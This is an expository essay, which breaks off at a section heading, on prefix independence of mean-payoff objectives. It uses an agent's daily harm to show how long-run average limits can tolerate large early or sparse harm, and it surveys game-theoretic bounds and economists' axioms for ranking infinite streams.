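# Prefix independence of mean-payoff objectives and the harm they permit early on

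## What a long-run average measures and why it forgets the beginning

A mean-payoff objective is a standard for judging a system that runs without end. It assigns a number, called a payoff, to each step and considers the long-run average of these payoffs. Game theorists have worked with such averages since the 1950s, and computer scientists now use them to specify controllers for systems with no natural stopping time. When the payoffs measure harm, the objective limits the average harm per step over the long run. The payoffs in any finite opening stretch, whether it lasts a day or a decade, have no effect on this average, a property called prefix independence.

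### An agent and its daily harm

Suppose an agent works with no planned end date. Every evening its operator records the harm h it did that day, from 0 for none to 10 for the worst possible. The operator tolerates an average of c = 1 unit a day. The day's payoff is w = c − h, which is negative when the harm is above the limit. A harmless day earns +1 and the worst day earns −9. The average harm is at most 1 exactly when the average payoff is at least 0. *Looking at Mean-Payoff and Total-Payoff through Windows* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2013) uses the same kind of shift to turn any threshold on the average into a threshold of 0, so subtracting the limit loses no generality. The largest absolute payoff in a single step, W, is 9 for this agent.

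To work out what the agent can achieve, we need a model of its situation. A state describes everything about the present that affects what can happen next. Suppose the agent looks after some equipment, which may be intact or broken. While the equipment is intact, the agent can act carefully or hastily each day. A careful day does no harm and leaves the equipment intact. A hasty day does 10 units of harm and, with probability 1/10, also breaks the equipment permanently. Once the equipment is broken, every day does 2 units of harm whatever the agent does, which is a payoff of −1.

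A run is one infinite sequence of states and actions. A policy is a rule for choosing the agent's next action based on the history so far, and it is memoryless if it depends only on the current state. "Always be careful" is memoryless, but "be hasty on the first day and careful ever after" is not, because the equipment may be intact both on the first day and later, so the agent has to know the date. The games literature calls a run a play and a policy a strategy. *Games on Graphs* (Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues, 2023), a textbook on the subject, defines a strategy as a function from finite histories to moves.

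A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a model with states, actions and known probabilities of moving from state to state. Often nobody knows the probabilities, or nobody wants a safety claim to rest on them. The usual alternative is a two-player game on a graph. The states become the vertices of the graph, and each vertex belongs either to the agent or to an opponent who stands for a hostile environment. A token marks the current vertex, and the owner of that vertex moves the token along one of the outgoing edges. Each edge carries a payoff, and play goes on forever. In the example, the opponent decides whether a hasty day breaks the equipment, and a hostile opponent breaks it on the first hasty day. *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Gaba, 2026) turns an MDP into a game this way, by dropping the probabilities and giving the chance moves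 to an opponent.

A policy meets an objective surely if every possible run satisfies it, and almost surely if the runs that satisfy it have probability 1. An agent that is hasty every day breaks the equipment almost surely, since the equipment survives n hasty days with probability 0.9ⁿ, but not surely, because a run in which nothing ever breaks is still possible.

### The mean payoff

Write w₁, w₂, w₃, … for the payoffs along a run. The average after n steps is

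A(n) = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / n,

and the mean payoff of the run is the number that A(n) approaches as n grows. The agent meets its limit on a run when that number is at least 0.

If a run eventually repeats a cycle, its mean payoff is the average over one cycle. Suppose there is no risk of breakage and the agent keeps repeating nine harmless days and one worst day. Every ten days it collects 9 × 1 − 9 = 0, so its mean payoff is 0, which exactly meets the limit. Bertrand and colleagues give a small game in which best play by both sides produces a single payoff of 4, followed by 2, 4, −1 repeated forever. The mean payoff is (2 + 4 − 1)/3 = 5/3, and the opening 4 does not affect it. On a finite graph, whenever both players use memoryless policies, the run consists of an opening followed by a cycle that repeats forever.

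The average A(n) may never settle. If harmless days and worst days alternate in stretches, each ten times as long as the one before, each new stretch pulls the average most of the way back, and A(n) swings up and down forever. Mathematicians therefore use either the lower limit, the lowest value the averages keep returning to, or the upper limit, the highest such value. Brice (2026), in *The Weak Negotiation Function*, uses the lower limit for this reason, while Gaba uses the upper. The choice can change how strict a bound on harm is, but both versions are prefix-independent.

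### Why a finite opening drops out

Let ρ be any finite opening stretch, or prefix, and let π be any infinite run that can follow it. Write ρ·π for the run that begins with ρ and continues as π. An objective is prefix-independent if, for every such ρ and π,

ρ·π satisfies the objective exactly when π does.

Equivalently, adding or removing an opening never makes a satisfying run fail. Brice states the property for payoff values, requiring that ρ·π and π have the same value, and the version above then follows for every threshold.

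The proof for mean payoff takes a few lines. Suppose ρ lasts m steps and has total payoff C. After n steps of ρ·π, with n larger than m, the run has gone through all of ρ and the first n − m steps of π. Its average is

C/n + ((n − m)/n) × (the average of π after n − m steps).

C and m are fixed while n grows without bound, so the first term tends to 0 and the factor (n − m)/n tends to 1, leaving only the average of π. Since no payoff exceeds W in absolute value, the average of ρ·π after n steps differs from the average of π after n − m steps by at most 2mW/n, which tends to 0. The two sequences of averages therefore have the same lower limit and the same upper limit, and if one converges, the other converges to the same number. Bertrand and colleagues split the average in the same way to prove the claim for the upper limit, and get the lower limit by reversing the sign of every payoff.

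Suppose the agent's first ten days are all worst days, every later day is harmless, and the equipment survives. The total payoff of the first ten days is C = −90.

| Days since the start (n) | Contribution of the opening (−90/n) | Average payoff | Average harm per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −9 | −9 | 10 |
| 100 | −0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| 1,000 | −0.09 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | −0.009 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

By day 100 the average is exactly at the limit, and it improves from then on. The agent has still done 100 units of harm, and dividing by n only spreads them over more days. The mean payoff of this run is +1, the same as for an agent that never did any harm.

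Early good conduct does not affect the long-run average either. An agent that does no harm for its first decade and then does 2 units of harm a day forever has a mean payoff of −1 and fails.

### Objectives for which the opening counts

Many objectives depend on how a run begins. A safety objective, such as "never enter a bad state", fails permanently once a run enters such a state. Removing the opening of a run that satisfies this objective cannot make it fail, but adding a new opening can.

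Total payoff, the running sum without the division by n, is sensitive to both changes. Bertrand and colleagues compare the payoffs 1, −1, 1, −1, … with −1, 1, −1, 1, …, which is the same sequence without its first step. The running totals alternate between 1 and 0 in the first sequence and between −1 and 0 in the second, so the total payoff, taken as the upper limit, drops from 1 to 0 when the first step is removed. The mean payoff is 0 for both sequences.

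The objective "visit a good state infinitely often" is prefix-independent, like mean payoff. A finite opening contains only finitely many visits, so adding or deleting it cannot change whether the total is infinite. A rule that the agent must pass inspection infinitely many times has this form, and an agent can satisfy it even if it first passes after a century. Gaba sorts the common objectives as follows.

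| Objective | Always survives adding an opening | Always survives removing an opening |
|---|---|---|
| Never enter a bad state | no | yes |
| Visit a good state at least once | yes | no |
| Total payoff at least some threshold | no | no |
| Visit a good state infinitely often | yes | yes |
| Mean payoff at least some threshold | yes | yes |

An auditor can prove from a finite log that an agent has broken a safety objective. But a finite log of payoffs isn't enough to prove that the agent has broken a limit on its mean payoff, because harmless days could follow forever. The auditor can't prove compliance from it either, because days of the worst kind could follow forever. The auditor can settle the question only by knowing the agent's policy or the states it can still reach.

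### What the opening leaves behind

Prefix independence concerns runs that continue in the same way. An opening can also change which continuations are possible, because they depend on the state in which it ends.

A policy that is hasty on the first day and careful afterwards has a 9/10 chance of keeping the equipment intact, which gives a mean payoff of +1, and a 1/10 chance of breaking it, which gives −1. Its expected mean payoff is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. The first day affects this value only through the risk of breakage, and its 10 units of harm do not count. The policy comfortably meets the threshold in expectation, even though one run in ten fails it. *Expectation in Stochastic Games with Prefix-independent Objectives* (Doyen, Gaba and Guha, 2024) distinguishes meeting a threshold in expectation from meeting it with probability 1. A policy that does the second also does the first,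 but the converse does not hold.

If the agent must meet its limit surely, the limit gives some protection from the first day. Bertrand and colleagues consider objectives that a run still meets after its opening is removed. They prove that a policy that surely meets such an objective never enters a state from which the agent could no longer surely meet it. Broken equipment is such a state, since every day there adds 2 units against a limit of 1. The agent therefore has to avoid hasty days altogether, including at the start.

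This protection depends on what the operator counts. Suppose the operator records only new harm and enters h = 0 for each day with broken equipment. The payoff on those days becomes +1, so the run with broken equipment has the same mean payoff as the run with intact equipment, and the agent can surely meet its limit after a hasty first day. The same can happen with injuries to people if the operator counts an accident but not the years of disability that follow, because the accident alone does not affect the long-run average.

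A run may still pass even if the count includes lasting damage. If broken equipment added half a unit to the count each day, the operator could record this accurately forever and the run would still pass, because half a unit is below the limit.

### Where the objective comes from

Long-run averages entered game theory through stochastic games, in which the players' actions and chance together determine the next state. *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* traces these games to a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley. In Shapley's version, play had some chance of stopping at every round, which kept the expected total payoff finite. Dean Gillette removed the stopping in 1957. Totals can then grow without bound, and *Exact Algorithms for Solving Stochastic Games* (2012) describes Gillette's payoff as the limit of the average reward per round. Jean-François Mertens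 and Abraham Neyman later proved that every such game has a value, an amount that one player can guarantee and the other can prevent them from exceeding, up to an arbitrarily small margin. MDPs are the special case in which only one player has choices.

Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski studied games without chance. Their 1979 paper, which Chatterjee and colleagues name as the first study of mean-payoff games, showed that both players can play optimally with memoryless policies, which look only at the current state. This is part of why mean-payoff objectives appeal to engineers, since such a controller is easy to store and check.

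Computer scientists took up these games for reactive systems, which respond to their surroundings indefinitely. In *The Multiple Dimensions of Mean-Payoff Games*, Doyen describes a system that drains and recharges a resource such as a battery, with the mean payoff as its long-run average consumption. The first hour of such a system's operation may matter little. However, Bertrand and colleagues warn that the model is suitable only when long-term behaviour is all that matters, and that "it cannot be used to model the beginning of the execution".

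The problem can also recur long after the start. Chatterjee and colleagues discuss a server that must grant requests from clients of different priority, with a cost for each delay. A controller can achieve a good average and still make some requests wait a very long time. They propose averages over windows of bounded length to rule this out.

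## Measuring how much harm an average limit permits

An operator can find out what an average limit permits before any agent runs under it. The method is to invent harmful histories, confirm that they meet the limit, and add up the harm. For each history the operator needs the total harm after n days, written H(n), the average H(n)/n, and the excess harm

E(n) = H(n) − c × n,

which is the harm done so far beyond the daily allowance. Excess harm is the running total of the payoffs with the sign reversed. The agent meets its limit when E(n)/n settles at or below 0 in the long run. This condition restricts the ratio and leaves E(n) itself free. The excess can be huge on any given date, and it can even grow forever, so long as it grows more slowly than the number of days.

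This example uses the same agent as before, with its limit of c = 1, but hasty days no longer risk breaking the equipment. An operator with a real system would substitute that system's limit, worst possible harm per step and step length. Step length matters because 1,000 steps last almost three years for an agent that acts once a day, but about 17 minutes for one that acts every second.

### A long bad start

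Suppose the agent does 10 units of harm a day for 1,000 days, instead of the ten days in the earlier example, and none afterwards. On day 1,000 the total harm is 10,000 and the excess harm is 9,000. The total then stays the same, so the average on any later day n is 10,000/n. The average first meets the limit on day 10,000, about 27 years after the start, and then tends to 0.

The same reasoning applies to any number of worst days, not just 1,000. If m worst days are followed only by harmless ones, the average first meets the limit on day 10m, so a history that opens with ten years of the worst possible conduct meets the limit a century after it began. A stricter limit only delays compliance. With c = 0.1, the original history complies from day 100,000, and because its average tends to 0, it meets any limit in the long run.

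The agent doesn't have to become harmless, either. If it does r units a day after the bad start, with r below 1, the average first meets the limit on day m(10 − r)/(1 − r), rounded up. For a bad start of 1,000 days this gives:

| Daily harm after day 1,000 | First day with an average of 1 or less | Excess harm later on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | falls by 1 a day |
| 0.5 | 19,000 | falls by 0.5 a day |
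| 0.9 | 91,000 | falls by 0.1 a day |
| 1 | never | stays at 9,000 |

The agent in the last row also meets its limit. Its average is 1 + 9,000/n, which is above 1 on every day but approaches 1 as n grows.

### Harm that thins out but never stops

Suppose the agent does 10 units of harm on days 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and none on other days. By day 1,024 it has done harm on 11 days, for a total of 110 units and an average of 0.11 per day. By day 1,048,576 it has done harm on 21 days, for a total of 210 units and an average of 0.0002. The total grows without bound, while the average tends to 0.

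A limit on the average accepts both the agent with the long bad start and the agent with the thinning harm. Prefix independence explains only the first, because the second still has infinitely many bad days however long an opening the operator cuts off. A rule that lets an agent exceed 1 unit of harm on only finitely many days is also prefix-independent, but it accepts the first agent and rejects the second. The average limit accepts the second because it divides total harm by n, and the result tends to zero whenever the total grows more slowly than time.

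Doubling the gap between bad days each time permits relatively little harm. If the bad days instead fall on the square numbers 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the agent does 10,000 units of harm in its first million days. Its average harm per day is then 0.01 and still tends to 0. The agent would pass even if the operator set c = 0, so an average limit of zero does not ban harm.

With c = 1, the quiet days between the squares eventually more than offset the harm done on the squares, and the excess harm becomes negative. But the agent can also do 1 unit of harm on every ordinary day and 10 on every square. Each square then adds 9 units of excess that no later day offsets, so the excess reaches 9,000 after a million days and grows without bound. The agent still complies, because its average is about 1 + 9/√n, which tends to 1.

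An agent can follow such a calendar only if it can count without limit. An agent with finite memory, in an environment with finitely many states and no randomness, would eventually repeat a cycle, so its bad days would either stop or recur at a fixed frequency. The pattern is less contrived than it looks, because a system that learns by trial and error can produce it by experimenting ever more rarely.

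### Harm that depends on chance

In the third construction, a fair coin determines each day whether the agent does 0 or 2 units of harm, so the daily payoff is +1 or −1. By the law of large numbers, the average payoff tends to 0 almost surely, so the agent meets its limit.

The running total of these payoffs is a random walk, which almost surely visits every whole number infinitely often. The excess harm therefore eventually reaches any given level, however high, and returns to 0 after each excursion. Its typical distance from 0 after n days is about √n, which is 100 after 10,000 days and 1,000 after a million. The probability that the excess reaches 100 within the first 10,000 days is about 32%. The expected excess harm is 0 on every day, so an operator who tracks only expected values would not notice these excursions.

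Chatterjee and Doyen (2011), in *Energy and Mean-Payoff Parity Markov Decision Processes*, use a small random system to make the same point about credit objectives, which the literature calls energy objectives. These require that a stated starting credit plus the sum of the payoffs so far never fall below zero. Their system meets its mean-payoff condition with probability 1 but has a positive probability of running out of credit, however much it starts with. Dantam and Mayr (2024), in *Finite-memory Strategies for Almost-sure Energy-MeanPayoff Objectives in MDPs*, likewise note that a run with a mean payoff of exactly 0 may or may not satisfy a credit objective.

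Keeping the average harm below the limit by some margin makes a large excess much less likely. Suppose the coin is biased so that harmless days have probability 0.55, which lowers the average harm to 0.9. The probability that the excess harm ever reaches k units is then (0.45/0.55)ᵏ, which is about 13% for 10 units and about 1 in 23,000 for 50. Any level of excess remains possible, but an operator can choose a margin that makes a given level improbable.

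### Optimal policies with an unlimited shortfall

Two recent papers show that an agent built to achieve the best possible average will not necessarily avoid these histories.

In *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, Yu and Heidt (2026) develop algorithms that learn policies with the best long-run average reward when some decisions are irreversible. One of their examples has three connected states and an exit to a fourth, where the agent earns 1 per step forever. The agent can exit only from a particular state. It loses K if it steps there directly, but earns 2 if it detours through one more state. A subroutine that looks for the quickest way to the exit takes the direct step. Both routes give the optimal average of 1, but the direct one leaves the agent K + 2 worse off, and K can be arbitrarily large. The designer did not intend this harm but asked for the shortest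 path, and maximizing the average did not require a different one.

Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, go further and show how large the loss can become. They study an agent that doesn't know the true transition probabilities, only a set of candidate models, one of which governs the whole run. Let rₜ be the reward at step t, between 0 and 1. Each candidate model has a best achievable long-run average, and α* is the lowest of these. To measure how a policy does along the way, they define its transient value:

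TV = the lowest value, over all candidate models, of lim inf u(n) × E[r₁ + … + rₙ − n × α*].

Here lim inf is the lower limit as n grows, E is the expected value, and the expression in square brackets is the agent's cumulative surplus over the benchmark, or its shortfall if negative. The weight u(n) is positive, at most 1, and never increases with n. With u(n) = 1, the transient value is the plain surplus or shortfall. With u(n) = 1/√n, it is the surplus or shortfall divided by √n, and with u(n) = 1/n, it is the ordinary average minus α*.

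One half of their Proposition 4.1 gives an upper bound on the transient value. If some candidate model attains the worst case α*, no policy has an unweighted transient value above a constant that depends on the bias, which measures how much better it is to start in one state than in another. If the weight tends to 0, the transient value is at most 0. So no policy can build up an ever-growing surplus over the best average in the worst case.

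Wang and Si give a model in which, for every weight u(n) such that n × u(n) grows without bound, some policy is optimal under both the lower and the upper limit of the average but has a transient value of minus infinity. The condition on the weight covers every rate of growth slower than linear, so for any such rate, such as √n or n/log n, there is an optimal policy whose shortfall grows faster.

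The model in the proof has one state, no randomness and two actions, a good one with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0, so the best average reward is 1. The policy uses checkpoints T₁, T₂, T₃, …, each at least twice as late as the one before. By the k-th checkpoint it has taken the bad action about Tₖ/k times, always in the last stretch before a checkpoint. The share of bad actions is at most about 1/k, which tends to 0, so the average reward tends to 1. The number of bad actions still grows without bound, and it outgrows the chosen rate if the checkpoints are far enough apart.

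In terms of harm, let a good day do exactly the permitted 1 unit and a bad day 10. To outgrow √n, it is enough to put the checkpoints at days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on:

| Day | Bad days so far | Average harm per day | Excess harm | Excess harm divided by √n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 5.5 | 450 | 45 |
| 1,000 | 333 | 4.0 | 2,997 | 95 |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 3.25 | 22,500 | 225 |
| 100,000 | 20,000 | 2.8 | 180,000 | 569 |
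| 1,000,000 | 166,666 | 2.5 | 1,499,994 | 1,500 |

After a million days, or more than 2,700 years, the average is still two and a half times the limit. It falls closer to 1 in the middle of each stretch, but at the checkpoints it stays above 1.1 until day 10⁹⁰. Under the long-run average, this agent complies as well as one that never has a bad day.

An average limit permits exactly those excesses that are negligible compared with n, because an excess that keeps growing in proportion to n would raise the average itself. A sufficiently patient agent can make the permitted excesses as large as it likes, but it doesn't need to. The good action is available every day in this model, and Wang and Si also construct an optimal policy whose shortfall stays within a constant under much more general conditions.

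### When the excess harm has a bound

There is one important case in which a limit on the average does put a ceiling on the excess harm. Suppose the agent faces an opponent in a game with finitely many states, the operator counts a single kind of harm, and the agent uses a memoryless policy that guarantees a mean payoff of at least 0 whatever the opponent does. Chatterjee and colleagues show that the running total of payoffs is then never lower than

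−2(|S| − 1)W,

where |S| is the number of states and W, as before, the largest absolute payoff in a step.

A memoryless policy fixes the agent's move in every state, so only the opponent still has choices. If the opponent could reach a cycle with a negative total, it could repeat that cycle forever and make the mean payoff negative. The policy rules this out, so every cycle the opponent can reach has a total of at least 0. At any finite time, harm above the limit can therefore come only from steps that do not yet belong to a completed cycle. Chatterjee and colleagues count such steps twice, once for the opening before the first cycle and once for the cycle still in progress. Each part has at most |S| − 1 steps, each lowering the total by at most W.

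A more careful count halves the bound. *Energy Parity Games* (Chatterjee and Doyen, 2010) describes a way to cut a run into cycles with a stack. The method adds states to the stack in order, and whenever it reaches a state already on the stack, it removes the cycle just completed. The states left on the stack are always distinct, so they form a path of at most |S| − 1 steps. Since the removed cycles all have totals of at least 0, the running total is at least −(|S| − 1)W. This agrees with a known result the paper cites, that a credit of (|S| − 1)W always suffices in an energy game the agent can win.

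For the agent with W = 9 the two bounds come to:

| States | Excess harm allowed by 2(\|S\| − 1)W | Excess harm allowed by (\|S\| − 1)W | Worst days in a row that reach the smaller figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72 | 36 | 4 |
| 1,001 | 18,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 17,999,982 | 8,999,991 | 999,999 |

With five states this is a real protection, because the agent can never exceed its allowance by more than 36 units, the equivalent of four worst days in a row.

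### Why the bound protects little

With a million states, the smaller bound permits 999,999 consecutive days of the worst possible harm, or about 2,700 years. A model that tracks only twenty yes-or-no facts has 2²⁰ states, slightly more than a million, and each further fact doubles the number.

The smaller bound can be reached. Suppose 1,001 states form a chain in which every step does 10 units of harm and leads to the next state, until the agent reaches the last state and does no harm from then on. This is the long bad start of 1,000 days, and its excess of 9,000 equals the smaller bound. Even if the agent could have avoided the chain, a memoryless policy that takes it still guarantees the limit.

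The bound also grows with W, so a single rare catastrophe weakens it for every state. Yu and Heidt's example has only four states, but when K is large enough to be the largest payoff in absolute value, the guarantee is no better than −3K.

The cycle argument also assumes that the policy is memoryless. Najib (2026), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees*, extends it to policies with finite memory. Such a policy acts like a memoryless one on a larger graph, where each vertex combines a state with a content of the memory. If the memory has m possible contents, the running total never falls below −|S| × m × W. Each policy therefore has a bound, but no single bound covers all of them, because m can be arbitrarily large. In a model with one state, an agent needs 1,001 memory contents to be hasty for 1,000 days and careful from then on. Najib's bound then allows an excess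 of 9,009, and the agent's actual excess is 9,000.

Policies with unlimited memory have no bound. The model in Wang and Si's example has a single state, so for memoryless policies the formula gives −2(1 − 1)W = 0, and an agent that meets the limit never exceeds its allowance, even for a day. In the same model, the policy with the checkpoints meets the same limit but can exceed its allowance by any amount. An operator who wants to rely on the bound therefore has to know that the agent's policy is memoryless, or how much memory it uses; knowing that the policy is optimal is not enough.

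Chance also removes the bound. The coin-tossing agent has one state and no choices, so its policy is memoryless, but it meets the limit only almost surely. On the run where every toss comes up tails, it does 2 units of harm every day. Chatterjee and Doyen (2011) explain that a probability of 1 is not enough because a credit objective can fail only after finitely many steps, and any finite sequence of chance events that leads to failure has a positive probability. A policy can therefore keep within a credit with probability 1 only if no possible sequence of events exhausts that credit. The operator can apply the bound to a system that involves chance only by treating chance as an opponent and checking that the agent meets its average limit surely.

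The last restriction is that the link between averages and totals can fail when an operator limits several kinds of harm separately. Chatterjee and colleagues prove this with a game of the following kind. An agent works at two sites. Each day at the first site adds 1 to its injury score and subtracts 1 from its pollution score, and each day at the second site does the reverse. Each move between the sites subtracts 1 from a third score, say for traffic. To keep the first two averages at 0 or more, the agent has to divide its time evenly in the long run, so it can never stop moving. It can also keep the traffic average at 0 by making its stays longer and longer. But the moves still add up, and the total excess of traffic harm grows without bound under every policy that meets all three limits.

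## Deciding whether early harm may be left out of account

An operator who limits only the long-run average accepts that no finite amount of early harm will count against the agent, not even 1,000 worst days at the start. Engineers have practical reasons for accepting this. Some economists defend long-run averages as the fairest way to treat people who live at different times, while others reject them because they give the present no weight.

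### Reasons for ignoring the start

Some early harm may be unavoidable. Suppose that installing the agent does 5 units of harm a day for ten days, whatever anyone does. No policy can meet a limit of 1 unit every day, but the agent can still meet a limit on the long-run average. Doyen and colleagues give tolerance of a bad initial period as a reason to study prefix-independent objectives. One of their examples is a trading system that behaves erratically while its parameters are being adjusted and only has to reach its profit target afterwards.

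An average limit permits more than this argument justifies. An allowance of 40 units would cover the excess harm that the installation causes, but an average limit would also accept an installation that took ten years.

Faults create a similar problem later on. If a fault on day 5,000 causes a week of heavy harm, the agent has permanently broken any rule of the form "never exceed 1 unit a day", and the rule no longer distinguishes a policy that recovers from one that doesn't. Under a prefix-independent objective, the run from day 5,007 is evaluated like a new run, so the agent still has a reason to recover.

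An operator who wants to count the start also has to decide how much it counts, which often means choosing a time horizon or a discount rate, parameters that a long-run average doesn't have. The choice can make a large difference. Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, reproduces a calculation of the return that would justify investing one dollar today for the benefit of people 200 years from now. The investment has to return about 16 dollars at a discount rate of 1.4% a year, and about 206 dollars at 2.7%.

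Discounting also favours whoever comes first, a practice that the economist Frank Ramsey called "ethically indefensible" in 1928. In *Impartial utilitarianism on infinite utility streams*, Nakamura (2025) starts from Ramsey's complaint and derives the long-run average from a set of axioms. One of them, finite anonymity, requires that rearranging finitely many entries in a stream of utilities makes it neither better nor worse. Nakamura also shows that the average, where it exists, is the limit of a discounted average as the discount factor tends to 1. In *A simple and general axiomatization of average utility maximization for infinite streams*, Li and Wakker (2024) reach the average from different axioms, so the case for it doesn't depend on a single set of axioms.

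### Why the mathematics is simpler

Let V(s) be the best expected long-run value that the agent can get from state s of an MDP. For any prefix-independent objective,

V(s) = the maximum, over the available actions, of the expected value of V at the next state.

In a game, the opponent takes the minimum in the states where it moves. These equations, which Doyen and colleagues call the Bellman equations, contain no term for the current step's payoff. But with discounting, each step's payoff enters the equation and influences the choice.

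In the example with breakable equipment, a careful day leads to a value of +1 and a hasty day to an expected value of 0.8, so the agent prefers to be careful. If hasty days could not break anything, both actions would lead to a value of +1, and one hasty day would rank equally with one careful day under the equations, even though the hasty day causes 10 units of harm.

The Bellman equations are not enough to find the values, since they also hold if every state has the same arbitrary value. Doyen and colleagues therefore guess a value for each state, group states with equal values into classes, and make two checks. The guesses must satisfy the equations, and in the parts of a class where one player can keep the run forever, the other player must be able to get within a small margin of the guessed value with probability 1. If the objective is bounded and the margin is smaller than the gaps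 between possible values, only the correct values pass both checks.

The method works because, when the agent moves only within its current class, the run almost surely ends up in a class that it never leaves. The steps before that are finite in number, so the run's value depends only on the class where it stays. If the run settles in class j with probability pⱼ, and that class has value rⱼ, the expected value is the sum of pⱼ × rⱼ over all classes. For MDPs, Doyen and colleagues describe earlier methods that begin with end components, which are sets of states where the agent can remain forever and travel between any two states with probability 1. The analyst works out what the agent can achieve inside each component, and then how best to reach the good ones.

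The method saves work by ignoring early harm. That is a reason to use it when early harm doesn't matter, but the saved work isn't evidence that the harm can be ignored.

### Chichilnisky's two axioms

The best-known objection comes from research on sustainable development. In *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development*, Chichilnisky (1996) proposes two axioms for ranking infinite streams of utilities, with one utility for each generation. The axioms require that neither the present nor the future dictate the ranking. For the agent, we can replace generations with days and utilities with payoffs.

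The formal definitions compare streams after someone has replaced part of them. Write (a, g)ₖ for the stream that agrees with a up to entry k and with g afterwards, and W for the number that a ranking assigns to a stream. Chichilnisky, in *What Is Sustainable Development?*, calls W a dictatorship of the present if, for any two streams a and b,

W(a) > W(b) exactly when there is an N such that W((a, g)ₖ) > W((b, s)ₖ) for every k > N and all streams g and s.

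In other words, once a ranks above b, nothing that happens sufficiently late can reverse the order. W is a dictatorship of the future if

W(a) > W(b) exactly when there is an N such that W((g, a)ₖ) > W((s, b)ₖ) for every k > N and all streams g and s.

Here the order of the two streams depends only on their tails. The axioms require W to be neither kind of dictatorship.

Discounting violates the first axiom. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, the discount factor is 0.99 a day, and the weights add up to 1. The days after day k have a combined weight of 0.99ᵏ. If a's weighted sum exceeds b's by 0.01, changes after day 528 can lower a's sum and raise b's by less than 0.005 each, so they can't reverse the order.

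The long-run average violates the second axiom. If run a has a higher average payoff than run b, rewriting the first k payoffs of both runs leaves a ranked above b, because the average is prefix-independent. This holds for every k, so N = 0 suffices. Conversely, if a ranks above b after every possible rewriting, it also ranks above b in the original runs, since one possible rewriting changes nothing. The average therefore meets both halves of the definition of a dictatorship of the future.

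Suppose agent A has the long bad start and does no harm afterwards, while agent B does no harm for 1,000 days and then 0.01 units of harm a day. A ranks above B on the long-run average, because A's payoff is 1 and B's is 0.99. After its first 1,000 days, B takes another million days to do as much harm as A did in its first 1,000.

The proof uses only the fact that a finite opening can't change the value, so it applies to every prefix-independent measure. This includes a pass-or-fail limit, if a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0.

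### Harm that buys nothing

A long-run average permits early harm even when the harm achieves nothing, so it isn't enough to reply that A's early harm makes a better future possible. Suppose two runs differ only on the first day, when one does 10 units of harm and the other does none. Their averages are equal, although the harm achieved nothing.

Economists usually rule out ignoring early harm with the strong Pareto principle, under which a stream that is better at one time and no worse at any other must rank higher. Lauwers notes that this principle conflicts with a dictatorship of the future. Nakamura replaces it with a weaker principle, which requires a strict preference only when every generation gains by at least some fixed amount. The fairness argument for the average depends on this weakening, which is hard to justify for a limit on harm.

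Nakamura has a reason for the concession, since Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that no complete ranking of infinite streams can satisfy continuity, finite anonymity and strong Pareto together. However, an operator may not need to rank every pair of runs. Lauwers describes a rule that compares two runs only if, from some day T onwards, one of them is at least as good as the other on every day. That run ranks at least as high overall if its total up to day T is also at least as high. The rule satisfies finite anonymity and strong Pareto but leaves some pairs unranked. An operator can therefore treat all days equally without ignoring the early ones.

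### Adding the present to the long run

Chichilnisky proposes to add two terms:

W(a) = λ₁a₁ + λ₂a₂ + λ₃a₃ + … + φ(a).

The weights λ are positive and have a finite sum, as in discounting. The term φ depends only on the long run and is 0 for any stream with finitely many non-zero entries. Chichilnisky compares the whole to a discounted sum plus a long-run average. Combining the two terms avoids the dictatorship that either would produce alone. She also proves that every continuous, additive ranking that satisfies her axioms has this form.

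We can apply a simple version to agents A and B, giving equal weight to the long-run average payoff and to a discounted average with a factor of 0.999 a day:

| Agent | Discounted average | Long-run average | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (bad start, then harmless) | −5.32 | 1 | −2.16 |
| B (harmless start, then slight harm) | 0.996 | 0.99 | 0.993 |

B now ranks far above A. But the operator has to choose a discount factor again, and a sufficiently good future can still outweigh a terrible start, because the criterion trades one off against the other without limiting early harm. Lauwers also points out that nobody can explicitly construct φ for all bounded streams. A practical version has to cover only streams with well-defined long-run behaviour, or use something like the lower limit and give up additivity.

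### Does an improbable future rescue the average?

Ng (2003), in *Appropriate discounting of future utilities need not be the dictatorship of the present*, argues that Chichilnisky's first axiom rules out too much. People will very probably not exist a trillion to the power of a trillion years from now, and giving them almost no weight for that reason is not a dictatorship of the present. Ng therefore also rejects the extra weight Chichilnisky gives to the infinitely distant future.

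This is a plausible defence of discounting, but it makes the long-run average look worse. Suppose that after each day there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the agent shuts down for good. It then runs for 1,000 days on average, and its expected allowance is 1,000 units. With a long bad start, its expected harm is about 6,320 units. Its average would first come down to the limit on day 10,000, but the agent has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of running that long, so it will almost certainly shut down before enough harmless days have passed to make up for the bad start.

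Basing the discount rate on survival probabilities also weakens the complaint that every discount rate is arbitrary, because an operator can try to estimate those probabilities. In *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting*, Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2020) weight each generation's utility by the probability that humanity survives until that generation. They prove that the method works if the expected total number of people who will ever live is finite. For the agent, the corresponding condition is that the expected number of operating days is finite.

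They also consider the possibility that extinction never comes. If this has probability ω, one version of their criterion gives weight 1 − ω to a discounted sum and weight ω to the limiting behaviour of the stream. With ω = 1, only the long run counts. This does not justify using an average limit for an agent that is certain to run forever, because this version assumes that an endless stream has the value of its limiting behaviour. Anyone who thinks that early harm matters in an endless run will reject that assumption.

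The average is easier to defend as an approximation for a long but finite run. If an agent runs for 10,000 days and at most ten of its early days are worst days, those days add at most 0.01 to its average daily harm. An operator could reasonably neglect that. But this estimate requires knowing how long the agent will run and how many bad days it can have at the start, and an average limit specifies neither.

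### Who bears the early harm

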